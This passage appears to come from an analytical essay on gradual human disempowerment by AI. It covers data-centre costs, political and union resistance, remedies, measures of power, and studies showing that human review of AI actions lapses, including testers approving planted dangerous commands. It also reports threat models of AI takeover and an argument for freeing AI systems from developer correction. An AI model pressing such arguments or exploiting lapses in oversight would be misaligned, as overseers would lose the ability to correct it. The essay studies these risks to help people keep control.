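Some places have seen much larger increases. Researchers at Cornell University estimate that in 2025 data centres raised wholesale electricity prices by almost 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and about 17% around Dallas, but had little effect in New York, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income*. Household bills rise by less because they also cover other costs, such as local power lines.

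The same study looked at who paid for new infrastructure on four large grids in 2025. Households caused just under $3.5 billion of the cost but paid more than $16 billion. Data centres caused $8.25 billion and paid about $3 billion. Their underpayment of about $5 billion is less than half of what households overpaid, so other customers must have underpaid too. Households overpaid because a rule divides costs according to past consumption, not because data centres outbid them. Regulators could change that rule, so political influence matters here at least as much as income.

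Bills may rise further as grids pay for capacity they have already bought. The grid operator PJM serves 67 million people. Data centres added an estimated $29.4 billion to the cost of four of its auctions, each for a year of capacity, according to Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are hiking electric bills for millions*. That is about $440 per person over four years, though businesses will pay part of it.

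Data centres also compete for money and building workers. The economist Paul Krugman argues that AI investment is crowding out the construction of homes and factories. He expects this to slow wage growth too, because data centres employ very few people for their cost. If he is right, tenants will face a shortage of homes while their pay grows more slowly. But high mortgage rates can also reduce homebuilding, so a fall in homebuilding during an AI boom doesn't prove his case.

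Abilene, Texas, the site of a huge data centre campus, is the closest real case to the land example. Rents there are up nearly 50% (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). The city's sales tax revenue was running 34% above the previous year's, so some residents probably gained. Rents may fall again once construction workers leave, and one town is weak evidence about what happens elsewhere.

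The measured effect on most American households is therefore small, but public anger about it is considerable. Energy Analytics' *Rising Electricity Rates* reports that in one series of polls, the share of people who blamed data centres for higher electricity prices rose from 28% to 53% in about a year. In July 2026, a congressional committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill that would make state regulators consider ways to charge data centres for their own costs, according to HEC Paris' *AI data centers amplify grid and energy price risks*.

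Texas went further on 3 August, when Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the state's main grid until they had finished an audit, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). Companies, mostly planning data centres, had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand. Most of those projects may never be built. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that the grid operator put only 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier, though that is still almost three-quarters of record demand. These figures are for electricity that companies might want, so they don't measure how much Texans have lost.

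The pause on grid connections doesn't apply to data centres that generate their own power. Texas also stopped issuing environmental permits for data centres in September but resumed in November. As of 28 November, there was no public sign that the pause on grid connections had ended. By then, Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to keep approvals paused until the state passes new laws, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

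Controlling access to the grid gave Texas leverage over data centre companies, which could no longer ignore its questions once it paused their projects. Before the pause, regulators had asked 377 companies about their water and power use, and only 28 replied, according to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. By November, companies had answered the state's audit questions about 93% of 465 projects.

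### Wealth that others can take away

People who become richer but lose power may not be able to keep their wealth. Ian Turner, another forum user, asked Barnett what people could offer AI systems that were better than them at almost everything. Barnett replied that people could trade land, businesses and investments, and live as retirees do now, protected by the law. He added that each person is already far weaker than the rest of society, which could easily rob or kill them, yet most people don't live in fear of this. Turner doubted that the law could restrain much more intelligent AI systems, and asked whether chimpanzees could have passed a law to keep humans out of their habitat.

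Retirees are a weaker example than they seem, because they vote and the workers who support them expect to retire one day, so both groups want pensions to continue. Likewise, people who could rob others also benefit from laws against robbery. An AI company's owners, or an AI system, might never need the protections that ordinary people rely on. They might still support property rights, since a government that can seize a pensioner's house may also be able to seize a data centre.

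However, a legal system can protect powerful people's property while taking other people's. Native American tribes held about 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934. Much of the loss came from a law that divided reservations into private plots and let the government sell land it considered surplus. The US economy grew enormously in those years, but many Native Americans were not citizens until 1924. British aristocrats could defend themselves much better. Until 1911 the House of Lords, where most members had inherited their seats, could block any law. So the aristocrats, Barnett's example of a group that declined comfortably, kept a great deal of political power for most of their decline.

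Turchin's *When A.I. Comes for the Elites* uses horses to show what can happen to those with no such power. After engines replaced working horses in the United States, the number of horses fell from 21 million to 3 million. Horses are strong, but they could not own anything, vote or rebel. People can do all three, so they would be in a similar position only if they lost those abilities as well as their jobs.

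Even a small annual risk can make wealth insecure over a lifetime. If a government has a 2% chance each year of cancelling someone's basic income, the chance that she still receives it after 30 years is about 55%. She could be twice as rich as her parents and still have good reason to worry about losing that income in old age.

### Choosing the future

Some people would object to losing power even if their wealth were safe. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity would lose an enormous amount of potential if people could no longer direct resources towards the goals they choose, even if nobody's standard of living fell.

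People seem to care about control for its own sake. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment in which most participants would accept a worse gamble to keep the right to make a decision themselves. But those participants were deciding about their own money. Hardly anyone has ever had a noticeable say in the future of humanity, so most individuals would have little control over it to lose.

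People would collectively lose the ability to change course. In a 2024 exchange in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Emre Kaplan argued that the changes AI brings will probably be irreversible, so it is worth taking more time to avoid a bad outcome. Barnett answered that the same reasoning would have delayed the industrial revolution. Another commenter replied that caution might still have been right at the time, because nobody knew the industrial revolution would turn out well.

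More fundamentally, Barnett argues that it is arbitrary to prefer human choices merely because humans are biological. He imagines parents who genetically engineer a child to serve them and forcibly rewrite any wishes the child has of its own. Most people would find this horrifying, and he thinks AI developers plan to treat AI systems in much the same way.

This objection depends on AI systems having preferences that matter morally, which nobody has established. Even if they do, that alone wouldn't justify leaving people with almost no influence. Someone could support rights for AI systems and still want humans to keep enough power to correct a mistake. Barnett himself favours granting AI systems freedoms gradually, because their behaviour is harder to predict than human children's.

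### When a smaller share becomes too little

Relative loss becomes absolute loss when people can no longer afford necessities or defend their basic freedoms. The land example can be turned into a test of affordability. If one price rises and the others stay the same, a person can keep buying everything she used to buy only if her income grows by at least

(growth factor of the price − 1) × share of her budget spent on it

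The woman who spent 20% of her income on land needed 40% more income to keep buying the same things, and her income rose by 100%. If she had spent 60% on land, she would have needed 120% more, so doubling her income would not have been enough. A tenant in Abilene who spends 30% of his income on rent needs 15% more income when rents rise by half. Someone who spends 8% on electricity needs less than 5% more when its price rises by 60%.

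Electricity prices alone are therefore unlikely to impoverish people whose incomes are growing. Absolute loss becomes likely when several conditions hold together:

- Richer bidders want something people cannot live without, such as farmland or water, and its supply can't grow fast enough.
- People's wages, investments and state payments grow too slowly to cover the higher price.
- Governments don't reserve a share for people, as Texas could do with electricity, or pay them enough to buy one.

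Kulveit and colleagues add that if AI systems become much better customers than people, companies may stop making resource-intensive goods for people or maintaining the infrastructure people need. Companies serve small markets when customers can cover the costs. But if half of a water network's customers leave and it costs the same to run, each remaining customer has to pay twice as much.

For most of humanity to reach this point, AI systems or their owners would have to control far more resources than they do now. Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that the most radical forms of disempowerment require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. Individual households can reach this point much sooner. A family that rents and lives on a fixed income could become unable to afford necessities while average incomes are still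 rising.

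## Could people notice the shift and reverse it?

People who are losing influence may object long before they run short of necessities. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for leaving this out. He focuses on those by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, which he thinks describe a society that slides towards disaster with little resistance.

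### Feedback that resists the shift

Feedback can speed a process up, as when political spending wins rules that bring in money for more political spending. It can also slow a process down. If each round of layoffs drives more workers into unions, employers will find the next round harder. Jedlička's main complaint is that both accounts include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process down.

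Jedlička points to workers who fought earlier machines. English textile workers known as Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots, which began in 1830. He says the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived, and the government hanged some of the Swing rioters and shipped hundreds more to Australia. But the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, so the farm workers got some of what they wanted even though their revolt was defeated.

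Jedlička thinks people who lose work to AI may organise better, because many of them are highly skilled professionals. They may also blame AI for layoffs that bad management caused, and the blame could matter more politically than the true cause. People whose living depends on the AI industry would be on the other side. American unions already differ along these lines. Some want more protection from AI, while the building trades are profiting from the data centre boom (Hsu and Martin, 2026, *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*).

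People's expectations about powerful AI can change what companies build. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people bring about because they expect AI to reach a decisive threshold. If people believed a forecast of disempowerment and reacted strongly enough, for example by banning the largest models, the AI they feared might never arrive and the forecast could turn out false.

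Jedlička also doubts that the shift would look the same everywhere. The European Union's worker protections and social insurance could soften job losses, and the Communist Party could slow the use of AI in China. People in one country might then learn from what went wrong in another. However, a country that restricts AI could protect its citizens' influence at home while losing influence to countries that don't restrict it. Strong state control in China might keep power from passing to AI systems, but it would leave that power with a few officials.

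The critique is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether governments, markets and culture could correct one another. They answer that relying on one of these to repair another can overload the first. Jedlička admits that he hasn't worked out when resistance becomes strong enough to matter. Authorities might suppress a revolt and end up more secure than before, and events could follow the gradual accounts for years before unrest broke out. His argument makes a smooth slide less likely, but it gives no reason to think resistance would succeed.

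### Would the people in charge allow it?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also makes a political objection. Only a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the countries that dominate AI. If they had truthful AI advisers, they would learn that they were about to lose control and would have strong reason to prevent it. They might still face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by competing whatever the other does, though both would do better if both held back. But rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate, because each can punish the other for cheating.

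This is an objection only to a handover to AI. The essay accepts that most people could lose power to those few dozen.

One of the researchers behind the original paper replied that formal power can become empty. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the name of the king, who has almost no say over how much anyone pays. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew that. If this is right, the history of monarchy is poor evidence for a slow and peaceful handover.

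The essay also lists reasons why leaders might fail to cooperate. The group that has to agree could include hundreds of officials, company owners and senior AI researchers, who may expect to live comfortably whatever happens. Two countries might each want to inspect the code and training data of the other's AI to check that it will keep an agreement, but neither would give a foreign AI system that access. A commenter adds that a leader might knowingly accept leaving everything to AI after a century of wealth and power.

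On culture, the essay objects that people would still choose what to read and watch, even if AI made nearly all of it. If AI content left some people addicted or miserable, others would see that they were doing badly and copy people who had chosen better. A defender of the paper could reply that culture shapes what people want, so whoever dominates production can change demand. Learning by example can also be slow. Cigarettes were popular for decades before most smokers understood the harm.

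The effects in the AI persuasion experiments faded, which gives the essay some support, though daily conversations might have a more lasting effect. One commenter thinks that even if groups defending human interests funded only 1% of AI-made content, their content might be nearly as engaging as the rest, because extra spending eventually adds little. People could still choose it if they preferred it.

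### Why people might act too late

The essay suggests that because the process is gradual, people could deal with problems as they appear, with the help of better evidence and better AI than they have now. That works only if they can still act once the harm is clear.

The benefits of AI usually come first. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that in an October 2026 poll, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally. At least 7% must believe both, and anyone who does has good reason to keep using AI while wishing everyone used it less, because if she gave it up alone, she would lose its benefits and change almost nothing.

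Each step can also seem too small to fight over. If twenty handovers each take away 5% of the influence people still have, people end up with about 36% (0.95^20) of what they started with. Someone who would object only if a single step took at least a tenth of her influence would never object.

By the time people object, they may be less able to reverse the shift. A union that loses half its members to automation also loses half its dues, and a strike by those who remain stops less of the work. Staff who could have taken over from the AI system may have retired or, like the Polish doctors, lost some of their skill. Any firm or country that goes back to relying on people also has to compete with rivals that keep using AI.

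Outsiders can't easily tell how close people are to acting. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose work Jedlička cites, imagined a crowd of 100 people. One will riot whatever the others do, a second will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on, so all 100 end up rioting. If the second person waits for two rioters instead of one, the first rioter stays alone. The two crowds are almost identical, so a quiet public may be close to revolt, and a public that polls show is angry may do nothing.

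### What opposition changed in 2026

Americans have noticed AI. In a September poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said it was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) found that nearly seven in ten likely voters in Georgia, including 61% of Republicans, wanted the government to do more to regulate AI instead of leaving it to the companies.

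Some of these fears match the two ways people could lose relative power. In the October poll, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54% saw a high risk of greater economic inequality. But people can be worried about AI without knowing which party to vote for. Labow reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more.

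Politicians responded most visibly on data centres, which voters can see and fear will raise their electricity bills. Before the November elections, some Republican candidates distanced themselves from Trump's support for building more of them, according to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*. Texas had already paused new grid connections. These responses may slow construction in some places, but a company can train the same model in another state and sell it everywhere.

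Unions got mixed results. City workers in Oakland, California, voted by 94.1% in October to authorise a strike. They wanted guarantees that nobody would lose a job or face discipline because of AI. The city then agreed to a three-year contract that requires it to retrain or transfer workers whose jobs it automates, rather than dismiss them, according to newmoney's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στην εργασία*. That is a much stronger promise than Hyundai gave its workers, though it expires with the contract.

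In Ontario, a union representing 14,000 hospital employees asked for advance notice of the AI that hospitals expected to use. Global News' *Ontario public-sector unions push province for workplace AI safeguards* reports that the dispute went to arbitration in August and that the arbitrators rejected the request as too onerous. Ontario law bars hospital workers from striking, so they could not make the threat that Oakland's workers made. Two disputes can't establish why the outcomes differed, but the difference fits the idea that being needed helps people only if they can withhold their work.

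Other disputes continued. Yale University's unions held their largest rally in decades after 14 months of talks. They accuse the university of introducing an AI tool without the 90 days' notice their agreement requires, according to Connecticut Public's *Yale workers demand fair contract, and reins on AI* (2026). In early December, staff at the news network MS NOW were preparing to strike, partly over layoffs caused by AI, and more than 84% of the union's members had signed a strike pledge, according to Common Dreams' *MS NOW Workers Set to Strike Amid Contract Fight* (2026).

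Employees of AI companies made their own appeal in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". A letter puts little pressure on a company unless the people who sign it might leave or refuse to work. But employee pressure had one clear result in 2026, when OpenAI's president dropped a planned political donation.

Legislation has changed less than you might expect from the polls. California's and New York's safety laws could help people notice dangerous failures, but neither gives people a share of AI income or a say in decisions about using AI. The Senate's 2025 vote against a ban on state AI rules may have mattered more, because it left the states free to pass stronger laws later. Jedlička is right that people resist, but so far they have won local protections and preserved some options without changing who owns or controls AI.

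### Payments that make people dependent

Proposed remedies try to restore a source of people's influence, such as income, ownership, a necessary role in decisions, or something they can refuse to supply. The most familiar remedy is to tax AI's owners and pay everyone else. In 2025, for instance, Restrepo suggested a universal income. It would raise the income workers could fall back on, so anyone who still had a job could afford to turn down a bad offer.

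In the running example, AI raises workers' total pay from 60 to 90 and owners' income from 40 to 910. To give workers 60% of all income again, the government would have to raise their income to 600. The extra 510 equals 56% of what the owners receive. Workers' income would then be ten times what it was before AI.

But the government would be paying 85% of their income (510 ÷ 600). Before AI, their income came from employers who needed their work and sometimes competed for it. The payments would repair the economy by relying more heavily on the state, which Kulveit and colleagues describe as shifting the burden. Citizens could not do without the payments, while the government would need their money less than it used to. It could threaten to cut payments in a region that voted against it.

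The same thing can happen with culture. If a government protects people from manipulative AI content by deciding what companies may publish, it gains power over what its critics can say.

In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the essay's author asked why such dependence would be new, since people already rely completely on the state, for example to enforce employment contracts and protect savings. A commenter replied that someone who loses her savings can recover if she can still earn a wage, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

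Payments are safest where people can punish a government for cutting them, as pensioners can in a democracy. Whether strong democratic institutions exist before the income arrives probably matters a great deal, as with oil money. Citizens would therefore do better to secure payments while the government still needs their work and taxes. Equal payments for everyone would also be harder to use as a threat than payments officials grant case by case.

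### A stake in the companies

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* sketches a way to make people depend less on whichever government is in power. The state would tax AI and give everyone some of the money, but the law would require them to invest it and spend only the returns. Their income would then come from companies, and parliament would not have to approve it every year. A government can cancel a benefit by changing its budget, but to take back shares it would have to seize property, which richer shareholders would have their own reasons to oppose.

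The plan would protect people's income better than their relative power. If they spent all their returns while total wealth grew by 5% a year, their share of total wealth would fall by more than three-quarters in 30 years. To keep their share from falling, they would have to reinvest part of the returns or receive new grants.

Shares also carry votes, which could give ordinary people some control over AI companies. But a fund manager would probably cast those votes for millions of people who never look at them. The shares might not be in the right companies either. One commenter pointed out that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, partly because of laws meant to protect small investors. Owners also still need courts and police to enforce their property rights, so the plan reduces people's dependence on the state but doesn't end it.

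### Decisions that need a person

Requiring a person to take part in some decisions would preserve the chance that somebody refuses. The Canadian Union of Public Employees, which has nearly 310,000 members in Ontario, wants contracts to guarantee that no employee is subject to a decision made entirely by AI, according to Global News. For example, a manager would have to take part in every dismissal. She might know that an employee's poor results came from a broken machine, or refuse to dismiss someone for complaining about safety.

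The rule's main weakness is that a company can comply by merely having the manager sign, for instance by giving her 200 dismissals to approve in one morning. To have real influence, she would need time, the relevant information and protection from punishment if she says no.

An employer also has to know where it uses AI. The Ontario arbitrators said that AI was everywhere in high-tech equipment and that suppliers often guarded the details as intellectual property. If a hospital cannot tell its staff which machines use AI, it will struggle to guarantee that a person makes every important decision.

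The essay raises a more basic objection, that reliable AI might decide better than people. If an AI system diagnosed patients more accurately than doctors, letting doctors overrule it could cost lives. The objection is strong in medicine, where patients and hospitals mostly want the same result. It is weaker for arrests or evictions, where people may need protection from whoever gives the orders. A narrower rule could require people only for decisions like arrests and evictions.

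### Bargaining together

People have more power when they can withhold something together. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* calls for federal policy that would give workers more power to bargain with employers who introduce AI. Stronger unions could win more contracts like Oakland's, but unions help only as long as employers need their members' work.

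*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that people bargain over information too. AI companies need articles, research and records of human activity to build their models. But anyone can copy information for almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Journalists, scientists or patients would pool their information in an organisation they trust, which would negotiate with AI companies over payment, permitted uses and what the companies must disclose.

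Suppose an AI company earns 100 with articles from 1,000 newspapers and 80 without them. Losing one newspaper would cost it only 0.001, because the others cover the same events. If each newspaper negotiates alone and gets half of what the company would lose without it, the 1,000 newspapers receive 0.5 in total. If they negotiate as a group and get half of the 20 the company would lose without them all, they receive 10.

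Regulators may see such a group as an illegal cartel, so Vincent and colleagues ask them to state clearly that it is allowed. Researchers would also need to find better ways to estimate how much a set of data adds to a model. The biggest weakness is that companies may already have copies of the old data and may need less new data from people as AI systems generate more data.

Personal AI delegates could help even people who have no data to sell. The essay suggests that many problems of overseeing the state could be solved if everyone had an AI system that represented their political interests. It could read every draft law and object to the parts that would hurt its user. But Anthropic's market experiment suggests that people with weaker AI systems would get less and might not notice. Whoever built the delegates could also change what they argue for. And even if a delegate explains a tenant's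 case very well, a minister may have no reason to listen.

### What people could still undo

Early choices can become hard to change even when nobody would make them again. Jedlička gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. Before the Civil War, American railways used more than twenty gauges, and each additional mile of track made changing to another gauge more expensive.

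Yet railway companies in the American South did switch gauges. Over two days in 1886, they moved one rail on about 11,500 miles of track. They had agreed on the date and prepared for months, and they employed thousands of workers who knew how to do the job. In Britain, Parliament had settled a dispute over gauges by law in 1846.

The same conditions affect whether people could take back work from AI. Rivals would need to agree on when to do it, or a government would need to be able to make them all do it together. It would also require people who still know how to do the work. A city can end a contract for an AI system in an afternoon, but a hospital that has relied on AI diagnosis for twenty years would have to train new doctors before it could stop.

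When a remedy such as a payment scheme is easy to change, people can fix its mistakes, but a later government can also abolish it. A constitutional right to the payments would be safer from hostile politicians but harder to correct if it turned out badly. The constitution could protect the right to payments and leave the amounts and tax rates to ordinary law.

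## Which measurements would reveal the erosion, and what do they show?

People can regain influence most easily while they still have the skills and leverage to do it, so they need to notice a loss early. That is difficult because there is no widely accepted measure of how much influence people have over the institutions around them, and the most familiar economic statistics are a poor substitute.

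### Growth and adoption can mislead

In the earlier example of an economy that grows tenfold, average income also grows tenfold if the population stays the same, even though the average worker's pay rises by only half. Median income, the income of the person in the middle, would better reflect ordinary living standards. But it would not show whether people's money came from jobs they could refuse to do or from payments a government could cancel.

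How much people use AI is also a weak measure of whether they are losing power. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short online essay, points out that everyone could use AI to write all of their code without losing power in any important sense. A survey of AI use would count two programmers as heavy users even if one designs the product and rejects any AI code that doesn't fit, while the other accepts everything because she can no longer follow the code.

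The essay makes the same distinction for art. An artist has power over a picture if she can realise a particular vision, whereas prompting today's image generators is more like curating what they produce. A commenter adds an example from music. A piano lets a composer write things she could never work out with her voice alone. Software for editing sound waves directly can produce any sound, but it doesn't empower her in the same way, because having many possible results helps people only if they can aim for the one they want.

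The essay therefore suggests combining figures on AI use with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job. Researchers could also test whether those people can predict what the system will do, or ask whether they feel disempowered. But self-reports can miss a real disadvantage. In Anthropic's market experiment, people with the weaker negotiator got worse prices but rated their deals as about equally fair.

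### Four tests of an indicator

A useful indicator would pass four tests:

1. It tracks influence, so it changes when people's ability to shape outcomes changes, even if the outcomes stay good.
2. It moves early, while people can still reverse the change.
3. It separates the effects of AI from other causes.
4. It is hard to game.

Early warning matters because lost influence may be hard to recover. Boudreaux gave RAND three reasons: AI systems in control would have to agree to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from thousands of institutions would be expensive and complicated.

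Separating AI's effect from other causes usually takes a comparison. The US labour share was falling long before ChatGPT, so a further fall is weak evidence of AI's effect. Suppose the share drops by 3 percentage points in industries that adopt AI early and by 2 points in similar industries that don't. AI might then explain the 1-point difference, but probably not the whole 3-point fall.

Gaming becomes a problem once an indicator affects someone's interests. *Technological Transitions and the Limits of Inference in Adaptive Educational Systems* (2026) describes two versions of this problem. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more they corrupt it and distort what it was supposed to monitor. If a regulator required doctors to overrule AI in at least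 5% of cases, a hospital could comply by having them change trivial details.

Few indicators pass all four tests. The labour share is hard for any one company to fake, but many things affect it, and it may fall only after workers have lost much of their bargaining power. The rate at which people overrule AI can change much earlier, but it is easier to manipulate and, as the figures below show, easy to misread.

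### Proposals for measuring power

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP alongside the shares of labour and capital, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would track how much popular content AI produces, and for the state, whether laws become too complex to understand without AI. Some of the data exist, but national accounts don't report an AI share. AI systems cannot legally own anything, so what they earn appears as income for their owners. Economists would have to estimate how much of that income AI produced, and the estimate still wouldn't show who directed the AI.

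Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking decisive coalitions, the groups that can settle a decision, over time in governments and other organisations. They also recommend considering a minimum human presence in areas such as military operations and critical infrastructure. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making. The main difficulty is finding out who really decides, since some formal voters may follow their AI assistants.

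The AI Power Disparity Index would instead compare groups of people, starting with technology companies, governments, universities and the public (including organisations that represent it). For each pair, the index would describe what resources one group has, how it can use them on the other, which of the other group's actions it can affect, and by how much. It would also include what the first group gives up by using that power and what the other loses by refusing. A technology company, for instance, has power over a university if it can shape the university's research by offering money and access to its models.

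This is close to Emerson's idea that power is always power over someone in particular, and it avoids equating money with power. But the index is still only a design. Experts would choose its indicators over several rounds of questions, seeing a summary of everyone's answers after each round, and those from the AI industry would have a stake in the result. The index also deliberately excludes any power that AI systems themselves might hold, so it could reveal power moving from most people to a few but would miss power moving from everyone to AI. The coalition measures, by contrast, can show AI systems gaining votes, but not which company controls those systems.

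*Tracking AI Influence* is an online dashboard meant to collect indicators and news of AI's growing role in the economy, culture and society. Putting scattered figures in one place would make trends easier to see. But a growing role for AI can help people or displace them, so such a dashboard also needs evidence of what people can still decide.

The most mathematical proposal comes from Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They treat power as the ability to attain many possible goals, whichever of them a person happens to have. With the settings they prefer, the formula is roughly

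individual power = log₂ (sum over all possible goals of the chance of attaining each one, squared)

Someone who could attain any one of eight goals with certainty has log₂ 8 = 3 units of power. Someone who could pursue any one of sixteen goals, each with a 50% chance of success, has log₂ (16 × 0.25) = 2. The chances add up to eight in both cases, but the formula weights reliable options more heavily. The score also depends on what people know and how they actually behave. A remote control that could do anything would add little to a person's score if she didn't know what the buttons did.

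To combine the scores of different people, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives most weight to those with the least power. In its simplest form, it is

group power = −log₂ (sum over all people of 2^(−individual power))

If two people have 3 units of power each, their group score is 2. If one has 5 and the other has 1, the group score falls to about 0.9, although their individual scores still add up to 6. If the stronger person then became all-powerful, the group score would rise only to 1. A measure like this could detect power becoming concentrated even while total power was growing.

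Heitzig and Potham designed the formula as a goal for AI systems. Calculating it for a country would require a model of how everyone behaves and what would happen if they behaved differently. The group score also falls when the population grows, even if each person's power stays the same. More importantly for relative power, the formula treats all goals alike, so being able to buy a better phone counts as much as being able to change a law. Economic growth could raise most people's scores while they lost influence over shared decisions.

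| Proposal | What it would measure | Do data exist? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures for the economy, culture and the state | How much AI does in each | Some | Whether people still direct the AI |
| Coalition measures | Who can settle a decision | Only where someone has worked out who decides | Who controls the AI members, and which options never reached a vote |
| AI Power Disparity Index | The power of groups of people over one another | Not yet | Power held by AI systems |
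| Online dashboard | AI's role in society, from several indicators | Depends on each indicator | Whether AI's larger role leaves people with less power |
| Formal measure of human power | How many goals people could attain, and how reliably | No real-world values | Whether those goals involve any say over shared decisions |

### What approval rates conceal

Besides override rates, Boudreaux suggests tracking how much time people have to decide and how many kinds of decision each AI system handles. Time is fairly easy to interpret. The manager with 200 dismissals to approve in one morning would have 72 seconds for each if she worked for four hours.

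Override rates are harder to interpret because they depend on how often the AI system is wrong as well as how carefully people check:

override rate = error rate × fraction of errors people catch + (1 − error rate) × fraction of good proposals they reject

Suppose people reject 1% of good proposals.

| | AI's error rate | Errors people catch | Override rate | Proposals with an error that people miss |
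|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10% | 80% | 8.9% | 2.0% |
| The AI system improves | 2% | 80% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| People stop paying attention | 10% | 17% | 2.6% | 8.3% |

The override rate falls to 2.6% in both later cases, but people miss about twenty times as many errors in the case where they have stopped paying attention.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes telling the two apart by sending reviewers cases that they should flag and counting how many they miss. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this kind. Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software, can ask users for permission before it acts. Users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show whether anyone reads them.

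Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but about 5% after seeing 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making the automated checker the default. But the drop during each session is hard to explain unless people pay less attention as requests pile up. Simon Willison, a programmer and independent commentator on AI tools, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make them safe. He adds that the checker would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

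Claude Code's users are much more critical of larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Even if they have stopped reading individual commands, they may still control the direction of the project. An override rate that combined plans and commands would hide this difference.

People also change how they supervise AI as they gain experience. In an earlier Anthropic study, reported by The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, that figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. They therefore gave up control by the first measure but exercised it more often by the second.

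Automated checking also makes override rates harder to interpret, because it changes which decisions reach people. Cursor, which makes a rival programming tool, reports that only about 7% of chats in its automated review mode interrupt the user. Suppose a tool used to ask a programmer about 1,000 actions, and she refused 30. It now asks her about only the 20 most doubtful ones, and she refuses 10. Her override rate has risen from 3% to 50%, although she now decides on only 2% of the actions. Researchers would therefore need to count the decisions nobody reviewed as well as those somebody rejected.

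Evidence from other work is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts used AI advice to judge whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their original answer to agree with the AI system. The change corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times, or in about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make these new errors more common, but it seemed to make them larger.

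Some people trust AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. One group followed incorrect AI advice at a rate of 3.9% and the other at 9.0%, but both showed algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to take a machine's advice, at a rate of about 45%. A high override rate may therefore reflect distrust of good advice as much as careful checking.

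Research reviewed in *Man and machine* (2026) suggests that judges don't defer too readily to automated advice either. Stevenson and Doleac found that automated recommendations affected judges' decisions less over time. The review calls for longer studies of how overrides change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice appears to vary with the task, the system's design and whether they are accountable for the result. A single national override rate that mixed judges, pathologists and programmers would therefore mean very little.

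Planted errors give a clearer result, but they mostly test whether people notice a problem. A commenter on the essay points out that oversight can also fail after someone notices, because people fear legal liability or the organisation responds too slowly. A better drill would follow a planted bad decision until someone stopped it or it would have taken effect. An independent body would need to choose the errors, since a company could otherwise plant easy ones.

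### Whether people can still work without AI

If people can no longer do the work themselves, they have little choice but to accept what AI proposes. The Polish endoscopy study is one of the few attempts to measure this loss of skill in real work, but it had no comparison group.

In an experiment in Turkish schools, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly gave some of nearly 1,000 students access to an AI system while they practised maths. Students who used an ordinary chatbot did better during practice than students who had no AI, but scored 17% worse than them in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided the problem. The students with the ordinary chatbot were failing to learn a skill rather than losing one, but a profession that trains its juniors this way could eventually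 run out of people able to take over from AI.

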